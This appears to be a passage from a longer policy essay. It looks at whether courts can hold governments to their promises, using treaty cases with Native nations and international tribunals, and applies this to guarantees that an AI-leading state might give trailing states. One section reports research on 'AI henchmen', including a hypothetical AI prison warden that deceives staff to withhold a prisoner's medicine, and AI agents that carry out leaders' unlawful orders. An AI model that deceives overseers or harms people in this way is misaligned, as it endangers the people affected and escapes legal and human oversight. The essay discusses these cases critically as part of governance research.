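In the 1820s the Cherokee held land in Georgia and three neighbouring states under treaties with the United States. Georgia annexed their land, abolished their government and courts, and began distributing the land to white citizens. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the treaties treated the Cherokee as a state. But he called them a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state, so they could not sue. He also doubted that judges should try to restrain a legislature's use of physical force. If the Cherokee had rights, he wrote, "this is not the tribunal" in which to assert them.

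The next case therefore needed other plaintiffs. Georgia had sentenced two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, to four years of hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, on 3 March 1832, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution* reproduces the order in Butler's case. The order reversed his conviction and went to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, which had tried him. It required nothing of President Andrew Jackson. Georgia ignored it and kept both men in prison.

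Jackson supposedly replied, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." The newspaper editor Horace Greeley first reported this in 1864, almost 20 years after Jackson's death. *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?* (Vladeck, 2025) calls the line almost certainly apocryphal. Nobody recorded it at the time, and it would have made little sense, since neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case. Jackson did write to a friend that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield (New Georgia Encyclopedia, *Worcester v. Georgia*). He was pleased that Georgia had defied the Court, though he had not done so himself.

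The missionaries got out of prison in January 1833 because of a different dispute. Late in 1832 South Carolina had declared federal tariffs illegal within its borders. Jackson wanted to enforce federal law there, which made Georgia's refusal embarrassing. According to The Conversation's *Trump wasn't the first president to confront the Supreme Court*, Jackson's allies persuaded Georgia's governor to pardon the two men. The governor also faced public criticism for holding them, and their own lawyers and missionary board pressed them to accept.

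None of this helped the Cherokee keep their land. In 1835 a dissident faction signed a treaty agreeing to move west, although the principal chief, John Ross, opposed it. The Senate approved the treaty with barely the required two-thirds majority, and in 1838 the army marched almost all the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma. Thousands died. The removal violated no order in *Worcester*, because the Court had protected the Cherokee from Georgia's laws and the federal government removed them under a treaty.

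### When Congress broke its own treaties

Under the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the Kiowa and Comanche could give up shared reservation land only if three quarters of their adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation, which the Apache by then shared. The government's agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. By the interior secretary's later figures, the agreement was at least 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre when the agreement gave them about $1.

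Congress had heard these objections when it approved an amended version in June 1900. The bill's title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. The president opened about two million acres to settlers in August 1901, while the appeal was pending.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf without a dissent. The justices held that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with Indian treaties, as it could with treaties made with foreign nations. They presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, declined to consider the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, and told the tribes to seek any relief from Congress. The government's lawyer was Willis Van Devanter, who later became a justice and voted against New Deal laws. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), Kiowa landholdings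 fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934. In 1955 a federal claims commission awarded the three tribes $2 million.

The Sioux had a treaty with the same three-quarters rule, in which the United States promised them the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, in 1868. After an army expedition confirmed gold there in 1874, President Grant confidentially told the army to stop keeping miners out. The Sioux would not sell for less than $70 million, and the government offered $6 million. Congress then refused to pay for any more food for the Sioux, many of whom depended on it, unless they gave up the hills. Only about 10 percent of the men signed, but Congress enacted the deal in 1877.

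The Sioux could not bring a claim until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They lost in 1942, tried again under a general claims law of 1946, and needed another act in 1978 so that the 1942 loss would not block their claim. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land's value in 1877, plus interest. It also limited *Lone Wolf* by requiring judges to examine the historical record instead of presuming that Congress had acted in good faith.

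Simple interest at 5 percent for 103 years brought the total to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have made it about $2.6 billion. The Sioux have never accepted the money, because they want the land. In *Black Hills still not for sale*, Nauman reports speculation that the fund has grown to more than $1 billion.

An independent court had ruled against the government, which accepted the award but kept the hills, much as Hungary kept its new supreme court president after paying damages to the old one. If a court can only award money, and only when the legislature lets the claimant sue, a state can break its promise whenever the thing it takes is worth more than the damages it is likely to pay.

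### McGirt and its later narrowing

The Creek Nation did better. Treaties from the 1830s had promised it a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma. Jimcy McGirt, whom Oklahoma had convicted of sexual offences, argued that the land was still a reservation and that only the federal government could try him. In July 2020 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, which left most of Tulsa inside the reservation.

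Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) held the government to its word "[b]ecause Congress has not said otherwise". He repeated that Congress could break its treaties but insisted that it do so clearly. He wrote that legislators might prefer to weaken a reservation gradually and let judges finish the job, but that it was not the Court's role to spare them the embarrassment. A court that takes this view cannot prevent a breach, but it can make legislators vote for one in public, which in Vanberg's terms raises t.

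Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, again by five to four, that states could also prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Fletcher's *In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states* describes this as wiping away centuries of practice. The four dissenters from *McGirt* were joined in the majority by Amy Coney Barrett, who had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, so one ordinary vacancy had been enough to change the result.

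Oklahoma's courts have also read *McGirt* narrowly. Alicia Stroble, a Creek citizen, lived on the reservation and worked for the tribe. In July 2025 the state's highest court ruled 6–3 that she still owed state income tax, holding that *McGirt* did not extend beyond criminal law, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma Supreme Court rules McGirt precedent doesn't apply* (2025). The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in April 2026, Bloomberg Government reported in *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). Law professor Pippa Browde estimates that about 200,000 tribal members in Oklahoma pay some $73 million a year in such taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact* (2026). She argues that in practice the tribe cannot add its own income tax.

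### What a foreign state meets in another state's courts

American courts protect a foreign state's treaties no better than a tribe's, although a foreign state can retaliate in ways a tribe cannot. In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the Chinese Exclusion Case of 1889. Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in California for 12 years, visited China in 1887 with a certificate that allowed him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates in October 1888, while he was at sea, although this conflicted with treaties with China. The Court upheld the law because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, even though the treaty may still bind the country under international law.

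Some treaties have no direct effect in court even when no statute contradicts them. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled for Mexico in a case about its citizens on American death rows. Police had failed to tell 51 of them that they could contact their consulate, and the ICJ ordered American courts to reconsider their cases. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the ICJ's judgment was not enforceable in American courts without legislation, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. Most theories of compliance try to explain why a leader would want to obey, but in this case the president wanted to comply and lacked the power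 to make Texas do so.

A government may also be immune from the lawsuit. The United States can be sued for money only where Congress has consented, and a federal statute bars the court that hears most large money claims against the government from hearing claims that depend on treaties with foreign nations. American states have a similar protection. Monaco acquired bonds on which Mississippi had defaulted in the nineteenth century and tried to sue the state, but in 1934 the Supreme Court held that a foreign country needed a state's consent to sue it. If the foreign country sues in its own courts instead, the other government can usually claim immunity there for its official acts.

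Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on foreign affairs and security. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to terrorism. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case without deciding who was right, because it considered the decision to attack the factory a political question. A government that breaks a promise to a foreign state can often cite security as its reason, and judges may then never rule on the promise.

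The Dutch constitution lets some treaty provisions override ordinary statutes, while British courts generally cannot enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into law. But even the Dutch government can withdraw from a treaty that has become too burdensome.

### When international courts work

An international court avoids some of these problems because the state that made the promise does not choose all the judges. But it also has no marshals to enforce its rulings. Carrubba and Gabel (2013), in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, use a formal model to explain why governments sometimes obey such courts anyway.

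Their main example is trade. Each country gains b when another lowers its barriers and pays a political cost c for lowering its own. If c is less than b, both gain from a deal, but each would do best if only the other kept it. The threat of losing future cooperation can hold the deal together. But the cost changes, for example when an election approaches or imports surge, and only the government facing it knows how large it is. The others would like to excuse a country in real trouble and punish one that is taking advantage of them.

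A court helps them tell the difference. When somebody sues, every member learns of the dispute. Other governments file briefs for whichever side they favour, and the accused government decides how hard to defend itself in court and in private talks. A strong defence is worth the effort only if obeying would be a heavy burden. The members punish a government only if it loses, fails to persuade them that the burden is too heavy, and still refuses to obey. They do this by not meeting their own obligations for a time.

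In the model, obedience is worth enforcing if it benefits the members as a whole. Suppose three members would each gain 3 from it and a fourth would lose 2.

| Cost to the government that lost | Net gain to all members | Response to a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 − 2 − 3 = 4 | They punish it | It obeys |
| 6 | 9 − 2 − 6 = 1 | They punish it | It obeys if the punishment would cost more |
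| 8 | 9 − 2 − 8 = −1 | They excuse it | It ignores the ruling |

The judges may want more obedience than this, but they cannot get it. The court mainly provides information and relies on the member states for enforcement. Carrubba and Gabel add that a court would serve little purpose in a treaty between only two states, since the two governments could learn as much by talking to each other.

Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz, in *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration*, reach a similar conclusion about the EU. They expect a government to accept an unwelcome ruling if it would have to defy the court alone, and to resist if other governments will support it. In 1990, for example, the court ruled that company pensions had to treat men and women equally. Applying this to earlier years of work would have been extremely expensive. The governments together added a protocol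 to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the claims, and the court accepted it.

Governments often lose. Carrubba and Gabel report that the EU court ruled against them in about 80 percent of nearly 1,000 cases between 1959 and 2000. The figure was about 90 percent at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in more than 83 percent of its cases. The WTO figure comes from a 2007 survey by Bruce Wilson, who concluded that the losing governments had complied in most cases.

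These records have the selection problem too. In an example from Carrubba and Gabel, a government breaks the rules 90 times, loses only six cases and obeys five of the rulings. Its compliance rate is 83 percent, although it gets away with 85 violations. A real case may be missing from the records for the same reason. EU law required France to consult the European Commission before rescuing the engineering company Alstom, which employed about 30,000 people in France, but in 2003 it began the rescue without doing so. The Commission called the plan illegal but approved a revised version the next year, and the dispute never reached court.

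The human rights figures are also weak evidence of how governments treat foreign states, because most people who bring such cases live in the country they are suing and may have allies among its voters.

Two WTO cases against the United States show how much the threat of punishment matters.

| | Steel tariffs | Online gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Main claimant | European Union | Antigua and Barbuda |
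| Final ruling against the United States | November 2003 | April 2005 |
| Retaliation the claimant could threaten | About $2.2 billion in trade | $21 million a year |
| Result | The president lifted the tariffs within a month | The restrictions stayed |

The EU had found a way to reach American voters by aiming its planned tariffs partly at products from states that mattered in the 2004 election, such as Florida oranges. Antigua has about 100,000 people, and tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. The WTO allowed it to disregard some American copyrights and patents instead, but even that was too small a threat. Both cases involved the same court and the same defendant, though they differed in other ways.

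A strong member can also attack the court. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to take new cases. A government that lost in the first round could then appeal and leave the case undecided.

### Two great powers that refused

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for mining its harbours and supporting the Contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, and when it lost that argument it stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court ordered the United States to end its unlawful acts and pay compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras $100 million.

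The UN Charter lets the Security Council enforce ICJ judgments, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. A group of Americans living in Nicaragua then asked a federal court to stop the funding. An appeals court dismissed their suit in 1988, partly because under American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. In 1990 Nicaragua's voters chose a new government, which wanted American aid and dropped the claim for compensation in 1991.

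China refused in much the same way. In 2013 the Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea before a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China did not take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea's resources, and ruled that China had built an artificial island at Mischief Reef in waters where the Philippines had exclusive rights. China called the award null and void and kept the island. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become the Philippine president two weeks before the award, did not press it for several years while he sought Chinese investment.

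Both refusals fit Carrubba and Gabel's model, since no group of states was willing to impose a large enough punishment. Neither claimant got what the judges had ordered, but the rulings still had some value. Nicaragua had a claim it could drop when relations improved, and later Philippine governments have used the award to win diplomatic support.

### Courts and governments that control the money

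Argentina's government was as determined to refuse as either of these, but it eventually paid. It had stopped paying its foreign bonds in 2001. By 2010, holders of about 93 percent of the debt had exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. A few investment funds, led by NML Capital, refused the exchange and sued for the full amount in New York, whose law governed the bonds. Argentina had waived its immunity from such suits when it sold the bonds.

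The funds won their cases fairly easily but had trouble collecting. In October 2012 NML had an Argentine navy ship held in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered its release that December because warships are immune. Judge Thomas Griesa in New York had already found a better method in February. He ruled that Argentina could not pay the new bondholders unless it also paid the funds, because the old bonds promised their holders equal treatment with other creditors. He had little hope of making officials in Buenos Aires obey, but the payments went through a New York bank, which would not risk contempt of court to help Argentina.

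In June 2014 Argentina sent the bank $539 million for the new bondholders, and Griesa stopped the bank from passing it on. Argentina defaulted again the next month. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who called the funds vultures, still refused to settle. Her successor, Mauricio Macri, took office in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad again. In April 2016 Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used about $9.3 billion of the money to pay the funds and other remaining creditors.

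Griesa's order worked because he controlled something Argentina needed, just as the European Commission could deduct Poland's fines from EU money. It still took more than four years and a change of government. The method also depends on the state being in the weaker position. Argentina needed New York's banks and lenders, and it was a US court that ruled against it. A state that owns the main payment routes is much harder to pressure this way.

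Whoever holds a foreign state's assets can act without a judge. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies blocked Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion of its reserves. Most of the money was in the EU, much of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. No court had first found that Russia had broken a promise, though the invasion plainly violated the UN Charter. The governments were more cautious about taking the money outright, partly because other countries might then move their own reserves. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to repay the loan with income from the frozen assets.

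Assets that a state keeps abroad can secure its promise where a court cannot, because the state could lose them if it breaks the promise. But whoever holds the assets decides whether the promise has been broken, and has its own interests. A Moscow court can order the return of Russia's reserves, but it has no control over the accounts in Brussels where they are held.

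## Court-based guarantees to states that fall behind in AI

A state that leads in advanced AI could offer its rivals a share of the gains if they stop racing or threatening it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that such an offer could make racing less attractive because rivals would lose less if they fell behind, provided they believed the offer. But the rivals would have to hold back now and receive their share later, when the leading state was at its strongest. Argentina eventually paid its creditors because it needed New York's banks and lenders, whereas a leading state might need very little from its rivals by the time it had to pay them.

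Suppose a trailing state has a 20 percent chance of winning a race worth 100 and would spend 10 trying, so racing is worth 10 to it on average. If the leading state offers it 20 to stay out, the trailing state should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 50 percent. Doubling the offer to 40 lowers the required chance to 25 percent, but it also doubles what the leading state would save by not paying, which can make the promise harder to believe.

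### What the proposals say about enforcement

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They leave it to others to work out how to deliver those benefits. Most of the other proposals treat sharing the benefits as a bargain.

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most optimistic case for a bargain in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so that each can gain only what the other loses. He then supposes that AI multiplies the total by 1,000, and that people value each doubling of their resources about equally. If the parties start with half each, an equal split of the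 new total gives each about 10 doublings, while taking 90 percent would give one party about 10.8. On these figures, trying to take 90 percent is a mistake if it carries more than about an 8 percent chance of a conflict that leaves that party no better off than when it started.

Drexler compares the outcomes as they look before the expansion and treats the choice as a single decision, but a state that promises to share must decide again later whether to keep its promise. Once the leading state holds 900 of the 1,000 units, handing over 400 would set it back by about 0.8 of a doubling, and it may no longer have any conflict to fear. His argument is a good reason to make a deal early but a much weaker reason to keep it. He does not propose a court or any other means of enforcement. He thinks weaker states could remain secure but leaves the explanation for later work, and he accepts that some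 people's desire for power over others remains a problem.

An older proposal, the Windfall Clause of 2020, relied on contracts. An AI company would promise, before it had large profits, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep such a promise if it bound them legally from the start. Courts can enforce a contract against a company more easily than against a government, since a company cannot pack the court. But a legislature can cancel private contracts too, as Congress did in 1933 with promises to pay in gold. Companies may also change their minds before anything is due. OpenAI began with a cap on its investors' returns, and by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

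Later work focused on governments. Dennis and colleagues and *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* (2024) both distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared benefits and joint laboratories as ways to attract signatories. Google DeepMind had already pointed out in 2023 that sharing the benefits might conflict with preventing the spread of dangerous technology.

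Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could break their promises, and that promises between states usually lack the courts that enforce domestic law. They give the example of foreign aid, where only five of 31 donors exceeded the United Nations target for rich countries of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. The contrast seems to overstate the power of domestic courts, which have often failed to hold their own governments to a promise.

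Justen (2024) gives the fullest discussion of credibility in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. He suggests that the United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises, accept international inspection, proceed in small reversible steps, sign treaties that Congress ratifies, and deposit something valuable that it would lose by breaking the agreement. He distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. A rival asked to give up its own AI programme might reasonably demand a share of power. Justen doubts that any of the usual tools would work once a leading state could break its commitments with little consequence. He does not discuss courts. A treaty is close to a court-based guarantee, but American judges let a later statute override it.

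### A lead that lasts removes the motive for insurance

None of these proposals applies the insurance theory or Vanberg's rule for when governments obey courts. This section applies both to AI by inference from how parties, presidents and weaker nations have behaved, and all the figures below are invented.

Under the insurance theory, a leading state would have a reason to protect a court only if it might fall behind while the court still worked. In the earlier game between two parties, no amount of patience could sustain the court once one party had more than a 62.5 percent chance of holding power. If a leading state had a 95 percent chance of being ahead in each later period, the court would be worth −2.6 per period to it (5 − 8 × 0.95).

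One reply is that leads in AI may be short. The earlier game picked a winner afresh in every period, which suits elections better than technology, where this year's leader will probably lead next year too. Suppose instead that a rival has a chance c of overtaking the leading state each year, that the new leader must then obey the same court, and that the payoffs stay the same. The court takes 3 a year from the state in front and gives 5 a year to the state behind. If k = 1 − 2c, and d is again the weight on the next year, the leading state obeys when

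d/(1 − d) − 4dk/(1 − dk) ≥ 3.

The first term is the court's value to a state that is equally likely to be ahead or behind in every future year. The second term subtracts the amount by which starting ahead reduces that value.

| Weight on next year (d) | Yearly chance of losing the lead needed for obedience (c) | Average length of such a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37.5% | 2.7 years |
| 0.90 | 16.7% | 6 years |
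| 0.95 | 7.9% | 12.7 years |

A government that values next year at 90 percent of this year will therefore obey if it expects its lead to last six years or less on average. This makes the reply stronger than it first appears. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues observed that most of the world could use freely downloadable models nearly as advanced as the best, so assuming a lead of a few years was quite cautious at the time.

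But the guarantee would work best when trailing states could expect to catch up soon, say in three years, and a broken promise would then do them limited harm. They would need protection most if the lead became permanent, for example because the leading state used its AI to stop anyone from overtaking it, but c would then be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the next leader will respect the court, even though that state may never have promised to do so.

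Another reply is that the parties inside the leading state still take turns in power and may want independent courts for themselves. A trailing state could benefit from courts that those parties maintain for their own reasons. Foreign exporters benefited this way from the February 2026 tariff ruling, which American importers had sought. A promise would be safer if some of the leading state's own firms or citizens would lose from a breach and could sue over it. But judges who depend on public support may not want to risk it for foreigners.

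### When the promise grows faster than the claimant's leverage

For a foreign claimant, the government obeys if t × b + r > v, where r is the harm that the claimant and its allies can do in return. A large transfer to foreigners would be easy to notice, so let t be 0.9. Few voters would punish their government for keeping the money, so let b be 1.

| Situation | Value of breaking the promise (v) | Voters (t × b) | Retaliation (r) | Result |
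|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payment were due at signing | 4 | 0.9 | 10 | It pays |
| Payment due later, leverage unchanged | 40 | 0.9 | 10 | It refuses |
| Payment due later, leverage has grown too | 40 | 0.9 | 50 | It pays |

In the second row, the result would change only if voters cared more than 33 times as much. Drexler's argument helps somewhat, because a very rich state may value the last tenth of its wealth at less than the table's figure. It would have to value the payment at barely a quarter of that figure for the promise to be safe.

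Some states have leverage that could grow with the industry. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to control the supply of AI chips. Such suppliers could do enormous harm to the leading state if it still depended on them when its promise came due. Most poorer countries have nothing comparable, so a leading state could pay the suppliers and ignore everyone else. Advanced AI might also help the leading state replace its suppliers, so they would be wise to bargain while it still needs them. Countries without such leverage would do better if the suppliers insisted on a deal that covered everyone.

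### Officials who cannot refuse

Governments' obedience to courts has so far depended heavily on people who might have refused an order to defy a ruling. Truman could not have kept the steel mills without managers, and Uribe would have needed officials to organise a referendum that the court had forbidden. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders could replace such officials, and soldiers, with AI systems loyal only to the leaders.

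Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is about 35 percent. If AI agents that never refuse take over eight of the jobs, the chance of full compliance rises to 81 percent.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "AI henchmen". Human officials may obey the law because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no such fear. It would avoid breaking the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble. A court could order the boss to restrain the agent, but the agent might then look for ways to break the law that did not put the boss at risk of contempt. The paper gives the example of an AI prison warden that withholds a prisoner's medicine by deceiving the staff. The prisoner goes blind and may have nobody to sue, because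 the AI is not a person under the relevant statute, the staff did not know, and the state is immune.

Their solution is to design AI agents that serve the government but refuse to break the law, and to keep other agents out of sensitive public jobs. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). If such agents held the eight jobs in the example, they could stop the order whenever they recognised it as unlawful. But eight copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, so they are closer to one safeguard than to eight. The government may also control the training that determines what the agents treat as law.

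Law-following AI agents could be especially useful when a government defies a court by doing nothing, as when Szydło failed to publish a ruling. If an AI agent routinely published every judgment and paid every award, a government would have to intervene openly to stop it.

A foreign claimant would gain less. If the legislature cancels a promise through the proper procedure, an agent that follows domestic law should help carry out the cancellation. Agents that obey every court ruling would also obey the rulings of a captured court. In Poland in 2026, they would also have had to work out which of the competing judges were entitled to give orders.

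### How fast a government can cut off access

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers to be sure of complying with the order, which Bloomberg Government called unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

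The restrictions lasted 18 days, which suggests how little time a court might have to act. By comparison, the EU order that reinstated Poland's Supreme Court judges took about 15 weeks. The United States had not promised these users access, so the restrictions did not break a commitment.

American customers lost access too, which may have given the government a reason to end the restrictions quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could cut off only foreigners. Few American users would notice, so the government might not have the same reason to end the restrictions next time.

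The June order needed no new vote in Congress. The US government already restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and in early 2025 Dennis and colleagues reported a proposal to put conditions on exporting the weights of advanced models, the files needed to run them.

Dennis and colleagues warned that a leading state could let others come to depend on its models and then threaten to withdraw them. It could also impose new controls simply to have something to trade away. A trailing state that accepted access to models as its share of the gains would run both risks.

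### A court in the leading state

The leading state could pass a law that turned its promise into an enforceable debt, gave up its immunity and let trailing states sue. Such a law would avoid the problems of the Cherokee, who had treaties but could not sue Georgia in the Supreme Court, and the Sioux, who waited more than 40 years for Congress to let them bring a claim. It could also give judges the authority they lacked in *Medellín*, when even the president could not make Texas comply with an international ruling.

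But a later legislature could repeal the law, and under *McGirt* it would only have to do so openly. Writing the promise into the constitution would help only if the constitution were hard to amend. In Hungary, a two-thirds majority in parliament was enough to replace it. The government could also leave the promise in place and appoint friendlier judges, or remove such cases from the court's jurisdiction, as Congress did in 1868.

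### An international court

A leading state could not replace an international court's judges by itself, and repealing its own statute would be no defence there. Using such a court would therefore avoid the result in *Lone Wolf*, but the state could still refuse to comply, as the losing states did after the rulings for Nicaragua and the Philippines.

On Carrubba and Gabel's account, a court with many member states would have a better chance of being obeyed than one with only two. A group of trailing states could set up such a court, but it would work only if the states with leverage were willing to use that leverage on behalf of the rest. The leading state could try to prevent this by offering the chip suppliers better terms. It could also block the appointment of new judges, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization, so the treaty should let the other members fill vacancies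 without its consent.

### Arbitration backed by assets in other countries

The parties could let arbitrators decide disputes and have the leading state deposit assets in a third country in advance. The trailing states would then have something to collect, unlike the funds that tried to seize an Argentine navy ship. Justen suggests such a deposit, which might go to the other side after a breach. The agreement could also copy the equal-treatment clause in Argentina's bonds, so that the leading state could not pay the chip suppliers while defaulting on everyone else.

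The deposit has to grow as breaking the promise becomes worth more. In the earlier table, a deposit of 10 would be enough when breaking the promise was worth 4 but far too small when it was worth 40. Shares in AI companies would probably grow in value along with the industry, and Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy such shares and pay the dividends to other countries. But the most valuable companies would probably be in the leading state, whose legislature could cancel the shares or tax away the dividends. Gold in a foreign vault would be harder to take back, but growth in AI would not by itself raise its value.

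The country that holds the assets is another weak point. Unlike Argentina's bank in New York, a bank in a small neutral country might fear the leading state more than the arbitrators, especially if it relied on that state's AI. It could also side with the claimants for its own reasons, and the leading state might refuse to deposit much after seeing Russia's reserves frozen.

### Benefits delivered early

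The leading state could instead deliver much of the benefit before it pulled far ahead. Hungary's dismissed judges won in court, but only after others had filled many of their posts. A trailing state would not have to wait for a ruling if it already had its power stations, trained engineers and money. Justen points out that some benefits are much easier to revoke than others. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, but nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure, which is useful and poses fewer security risks.

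Delivering the benefits early puts the leading state at risk instead, because the recipient could take them and keep racing. The EU had a similar problem when it released €10.2 billion to Hungary in 2023 and got few further reforms. Phased payments can protect both sides for a while. Suppose the leading state owes 10 a year, and the trailing state has paused its AI programme without dismantling it. If the leading state would lose 15 a year when the trailing state restarted its programme, it has reason to keep paying. Once the gap is so wide that it would lose only 5, it would do better to stop. Phased payments would therefore protect the early benefits, but the largest gains from AI might come later, after the leading state has lost this reason to pay.

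### Shared control of computing power

Trailing states could also hold some of the controls themselves. The leading state might place part of its computing power in data centres that could not run its most advanced systems without the consent of several governments. Features built into the chips might enforce this, though Dennis and colleagues say such hardware still needs a lot of research. Justen would call this arrangement power-sharing. Its main advantage is that the leading state could not defy a ruling by doing nothing, because it would need the others' permission to keep running the systems.

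Putting the chips in another country would not be enough, because a leading state could forbid its companies to run their models in foreign data centres, much as the June 2026 order covered foreign nationals wherever they were. The trailing states would therefore need legal and technical control as well. A leading state could also build new data centres outside the arrangement. If 60 percent of its computing power started under shared control, and it doubled the rest every year without adding to the shared part, the shared part would fall to about 27 percent in two years. The agreement would have to cover new data centres, and inspectors would have to be able to find them.

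Sharing control could also spread dangerous capabilities, or let one government block useful work to get a better deal. The agreement could therefore require a court to find a breach before any government withheld consent. The trailing states could carry out that ruling themselves, without relying on the leading state's officials.
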